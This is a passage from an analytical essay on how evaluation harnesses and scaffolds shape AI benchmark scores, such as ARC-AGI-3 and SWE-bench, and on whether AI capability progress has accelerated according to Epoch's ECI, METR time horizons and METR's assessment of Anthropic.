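The obvious way to compare two models is to give both the same harness. ARC Prize's official tests at first gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because ARC Prize held that a truly general system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. The human testers had no tools either.

But one harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning as they work. They rely on it, so a harness that discards it would hurt them more than it would hurt models that do more of their thinking in visible replies. A model could therefore lead in the Standard harness partly because that harness suits it better.

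The score from OpenAI's own harness is a better guide to the performance users get. OpenAI recommends testing its models with retained reasoning and compaction because ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, use both. These are documented features that any customer can switch on, and neither was designed for puzzle games. However, customers who build on OpenAI's older interface may not get the performance this score reflects.

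*ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up in commercial products. Its example is chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a way to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of o1. If this continues, a fixed harness will gradually become less like the products people use.

Developers who choose their own harness can try many settings and publish only the best result. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model encourages this, and Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, call it "benchmaxxing". There was a mild case at Astra's launch. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave a score of 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, while the published post used a score 1.3 points higher, from the run at high effort. That difference hardly matters here, but the same choice could decide a close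 contest between two companies.

To find out the most that a model can do, evaluators can let anyone build the best harness possible. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold called Schema, which works roughly as follows:

1. The model writes a program that predicts how the game will respond to each action.
2. The scaffold replays all the recorded moves through the program and reports any wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
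3. The scaffold searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal the model has chosen.
4. It carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something unexpected.

Simulated moves don't count as actions, so the agent can try thousands of them without lowering its score. Combining the results from Zeng's team with those from OpenAI shows how far the harness can move one model, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, on the 25 public games:

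| Harness | What it adds | Sol's score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, July 2026 | Brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | Lasting notes and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | A tested simulator and a planner | 96.7% |

None of these is Sol's "true" score. Even 96.7% is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may build a better scaffold. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code and 99.2% in Schema. It trailed Sol when each model ran in its own company's programming tool and led in Schema, but both gaps were worth less than one game, so the change in ranking means little.

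A harness built for the highest score can also overfit, working on the games its designers knew but failing on others. As an extreme example, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested these harnesses on the rest. With Duke University's harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness.

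Zeng's team ran the tests itself and used only public games, so overfitting is a real concern. The best evidence against it is that Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a separate benchmark of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, Astra solved 19 of DiG-bench's 21 public games with Schema and 11 with the basic harness. At maximum effort, it solved all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. The method evidently isn't limited to ARC-AGI-3, though a test on private games would be more convincing.

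The same distinction applies to ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize tests models on it without tools or an agent scaffold. Johan Land reportedly reached 72.9% with a system built around existing models. Such a score shows what people can achieve with the available models, but not that any of them has improved. Astra's 99.9% is closer to a score for a model, because Astra relied on general features that OpenAI supplies with it.

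A team from Nvidia won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with a score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The team used synthetic data and trained a small model further during the test. This tailored the training rather than the harness, so a rule about harnesses alone would not cover it, but the score is still weak evidence of how the model would do on other kinds of problem.

### How often scaffolds agree on the better model

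If every scaffold ranked models in the same order, evaluators could use any of them to find the best model. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined this with results from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, estimates how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks:

r = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + P + E/n)

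M is the variance from some models being better overall, T is the variance from models being better at different tasks, and P is the variance from models being better suited to different scaffolds. E is the remaining variance, including chance, and n is the number of tasks. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect r. When n is very large, the terms divided by n are close to zero. Then, if M is 4 and P is 1, r is 0.8 and the rankings are similar across scaffolds. If M is 1 and P is 4, r is 0.2, and changing the scaffold can easily change which model comes first.

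The estimates ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and a specialised one, so two good scaffolds of the same type might agree more often. The measure also falls when the models are close in ability, even if the benchmark is well made. The range is good evidence that agreement varies widely between benchmarks, but the individual values are rough.

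Adding tasks to a benchmark often does little to make its ranking of models more reliable. On a related scale from 0 to 1, Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of Online Mind2Web's model ranking at 0.148, and unlimited similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were far more reliable, scoring between 0.935 and 0.994 across the nine benchmarks. A leaderboard can therefore reliably show which combination works best without reliably showing which model is best. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help more, raising the projected reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

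Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the question directly with three closely matched models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used a minimal harness, an improved one with better context handling and retries, and a full one that also checked the agent's work:

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
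| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

A different model led with each harness, but chance could have produced these changes in order, because the best and worst models were never more than 5 points apart with the same harness and each score is the average of only two runs. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are more convincing, although the researchers deliberately made the three harnesses very different.

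### Is disclosure enough?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a Harness Card describing the running environment and its limits, tools, context handling, retry rules, logs, checks on the agent's work, and the agent's permissions. Evaluators would either use one harness for all models or vary both models and harnesses in a planned way. Hardy and colleagues add that evaluators should state whether they are ranking models or whole systems.

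Astra's launch is a good test of whether disclosure prevents misleading comparisons, because ARC Prize disclosed nearly everything. It published both scores on the first day, with a table of results at every effort level, the testing code and replays of the games. The misleading comparison with Sol's 7.8% still spread, which suggests that labelling a score doesn't help if people repeat the number without the label.

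A Harness Card would have shown that the two harnesses handled context differently, but measuring the 36-point difference this made at maximum effort required a second run. The card also wouldn't show how many other harnesses a company had tried first. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop companies from choosing a harness strategically. Companies could report how many configurations they tried, or commit to one harness before testing begins. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI, quoted by TNW, suggests that they also explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

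Outsiders also can't see all of the harness. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, and it acknowledges in its paper that a company could run its own tools behind its interface. Only the company could fill in that part of a Harness Card, and outsiders would have to trust what it reported.

ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more. The policy also describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official test, which is consistent with the paper's description. If the public games are easier, Schema's score of 99.2% on them is less impressive.

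Disclosure is therefore necessary for comparing models, but it is not enough. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses on the same tasks. Here, that would mean running Astra and a rival on the same private games in both the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. If Astra led in both, its lead probably would not be due to the choice of harness.

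## Whether overall progress has slowed

AI progress as a whole does not appear to have slowed. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon track it by putting results from many tests on one scale. Both show faster progress after 2024, and neither shows a later slowdown. But they rely mostly on tasks that software can check, and a better harness can raise scores on both.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

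Because benchmarks saturate, no single test can track progress from GPT-3.5 to today's models. The ECI links easy and hard tests through models that took more than one of them. Epoch AI uses the S-shaped curve described earlier. It gives each model a single ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

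A program then finds the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose that an easy test has a difficulty of 125, a hard one has a difficulty of 145, and both have a slope of 0.2:

| Model's ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 5% |
| 140 | 95% | 27% |
| 150 | 99% | 73% |

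The easy test almost stops registering progress after the second model, but the hard test shows that the third is much better.

This method can't distinguish a better model from a better harness. If a new scaffold raised the second model's score on the hard test from 27% to 50%, that result would suggest an ability of 145 instead of 140. One test has limited influence on the index, but a scaffold that helped as much on most tests would raise the model's index score by about 5 points. Between December 2024 and November 2025, the record score published by Epoch AI took nearly five months to rise that much.

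The index compares models at different reasoning settings. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.1 at "high" and GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", which allows more reasoning. GPT-5.2 scores 1.8 points higher, and some of that difference may come from the setting.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. This let its original study combine three benchmarks that would otherwise have had no common scale. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, they ranged from software tasks that take a few seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

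P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

P is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the human working time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%.

If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the model completes 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete four-hour tasks, because its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

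METR has said that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the tasks it was using in May 2026, because few of those tasks are that long. With the same β, a model with a 32-hour horizon succeeds on a 16-hour task 65% of the time, and a model with a 64-hour horizon succeeds 77% of the time. Over ten such tasks, the expected difference is about one success, so a lucky run or a faulty task could double the estimated horizon.

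Some people have tried to get past this limit by converting ECI scores into time horizons. The forum essay *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* starts from METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and adds 2.86 doublings for Claude Mythos Preview's higher ECI score, which gives 87 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the relationship between the two measures still holding where METR has almost no tasks to check it.

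Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and reported much faster growth, which the essay *METR Time Horizons* puts at tenfold a year. METR re-estimated older models such as GPT-4 on the new tasks, so the faster trend doesn't simply come from comparing old models on one test with new models on another. But a suite with more long tasks can measure recent models better, and the earlier estimate of a speed-up in 2024 used only six data points.

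In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the trend before the update. The models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

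### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates are close to the release of the first reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether reasoning models explain the change. It examines the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including a straight line, a line that bends once and a curve that rises ever more steeply. It fitted them only to the earlier models, checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. This is stricter than choosing the curve that best fits the whole history, because a flexible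 curve can fit past results closely and still forecast badly.

On every measure except WeirdML, the most accurate forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

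Epoch AI warns that the split isn't clean. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time. From the published ECI scores, a rough comparison with pretraining is possible:

| OpenAI model | ECI score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.8 | 120.6 to 133.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 131.4 to 139.3 |
| o1, high reasoning | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |

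GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, so their 12-point difference probably comes almost entirely from post-training and longer reasoning. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's big step in pretraining, scored about 7 points higher than GPT-4o. The intervals are wide, and GPT-4.5 may also have had better post-training, but the comparison suggests that larger pretraining runs were helping in early 2025 and that reasoning helped more.

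WeirdML V2 is the most important exception for the harness question. It gives every model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and a single straight line fits its results best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on other benchmarks comes from models learning to use the tools and longer budgets those benchmarks allow. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out that progress sped up there too.

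The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

This analysis dates from April 2026, before most of that year's models were released. At that point, the ECI had not accelerated a second time to match the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but it had not stalled either.

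### METR's study of Anthropic

Data from inside Anthropic suggests a further speed-up that isn't clear from public models. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

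The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for all of METR's analytic choices. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the lower figure may arise because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

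The estimated speedup depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. Suppose Anthropic's scores now rise by 19 points a year. If they used to rise by 10 points a year, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, but if better testing of the old models would have shown a yearly rise of 13.6 points, it is only 1.4 times as fast. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

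The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher figure because it added newer internal models. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Even thezvi, who finds the acceleration convincing, grants that the results for public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace.

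METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but it calls this figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes contributed a lot in late 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into their answers and faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

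Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment for the study, and its access to unreleased results makes its conclusion better informed than any outside estimate, but readers still have to take the conclusion partly on trust.

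### What the study implies for pure scaling

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not continued growth. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this study, explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and compute multipliers, which are improvements that make each unit of compute more effective.

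Suppose training compute and compute multipliers each grow fourfold a year, so that effective compute grows 16-fold. For progress to be twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 256-fold in a year, as much as it previously grew in two. If training compute still grows only fourfold, compute multipliers would have to grow 64-fold, as much as they previously grew in three years. Cotra estimates that they would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

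In this example, pure scaling contributes as much each year as it used to, but its share of progress (on a logarithmic scale) falls from half to a quarter. The study is therefore evidence that the extra progress came from something other than pure scaling. It doesn't show that adding compute had stopped working. METR also saw no evidence that limits on training compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this because it had changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

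Finding new compute multipliers takes compute as well as labour, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour if experiment compute doesn't change. Discovering improvements three times as fast then takes nine times the labour. Her final estimate of about tenfold is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, but the agreement adds little support because her model is deliberately simple and METR considers the polls very weak.

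### Evidence from real work

Work tasks are often harder to specify and grade than benchmark tasks. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours had doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. He points out that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, which favours clear-cut problems over messy ordinary work. He says that records from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than implied by METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of rapid progress.

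METR's curve separates Naam's claim about the level of ability from his claim about its growth. If OpenAI's tasks typically take three hours and β stays at 0.6, a 23% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about 45 minutes, and 46% implies about two and a half hours. That is a doubling every four months, as fast as METR's benchmark trend. But Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. If benchmark horizons had kept doubling every four months, they would have reached 48 hours by October, almost 20 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's real-work tasks.

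This strongly supports Naam's claim about the level of ability but doesn't settle his claim about growth, because the result depends on β. If β is 1, meaning that success on real tasks falls more steeply with task length, the same data imply a doubling only about every seven months. Naam's evidence of slower growth at 80% success also covers just four months, and results at that threshold depend more on how often models fail at short tasks. A model could be improving rapidly on long tasks while vague instructions and missing information keep it from becoming reliable on short ones.

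Other evidence supports his broader complaint. METR found in March 2026 that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the project. In METR's latest tests, every AI-designed evaluation failed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

METR replies that the bias can run in either direction. In its study of Anthropic, METR warns that the company's index may overstate the acceleration because it favours checkable tasks, as Chan and Huamani also report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR saw signs that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. A success rate at work can also understate progress, because staff may give models harder tasks of the same length as the models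 improve. The rate then rises more slowly than it would on a fixed set of tasks.

Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detail than OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the acceleration METR found there extends to messy work. His argument is a good reason to reject forecasts that convert a benchmark horizon directly into the length of project a model can handle. But his sources show the models improving, so it is not evidence of a plateau.

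### Separating better models from better harnesses

To find out how much of a trend comes from the models, evaluators have to run at least one old model in a new harness and one new model in an old harness. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores given earlier do this for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. They make it possible to divide the 27.7-point difference between GPT-5 in Terminus 2 and GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI, the better scaffold for both models:

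| Change | With the other part old | With the other part new | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model (GPT-5 to GPT-5.2) | 18.8 points | 13.3 points | 16 points |
| New scaffold (Terminus 2 to Codex CLI) | 14.4 points | 8.9 points | 12 points |

By this calculation, the model accounts for 58% of the difference and the scaffold for 42%. Both scaffolds were available for both models, so "old" and "new" are only labels.

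Few published series do all of this. The mini-SWE-agent results on SWE-bench Verified and ARC Prize's Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 at least use the same software for successive models. METR reruns older models when it changes its tasks, but it has tuned its scaffolds unevenly. The ECI combines results from many tests, so the consistency of its trend depends on how consistent their harnesses are.

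No published calculation removes the effect of harnesses from the whole trend, but arithmetic limits how much they could explain. A single harness improvement raises the time horizon once and then leaves its growth rate unchanged. To turn a doubling every seven months into one every four months, harnesses would have to multiply the horizon by about 2.4 every year, on top of whatever they contributed to the slower trend.

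The Terminal-Bench scores allow a rough estimate of the harness's effect. If success there followed METR's curve with β at 0.6, switching to the better scaffold would add about 0.8 doublings of the time horizon, or three months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in the same scaffold would add about 1.1 doublings, and OpenAI released the two models four months apart. On this one test, the models improved about as fast as METR's trend with the scaffold unchanged. An unnoticed change of harness could therefore hide or mimic a few months of progress, but it is unlikely to account for most of the growth since 2024.
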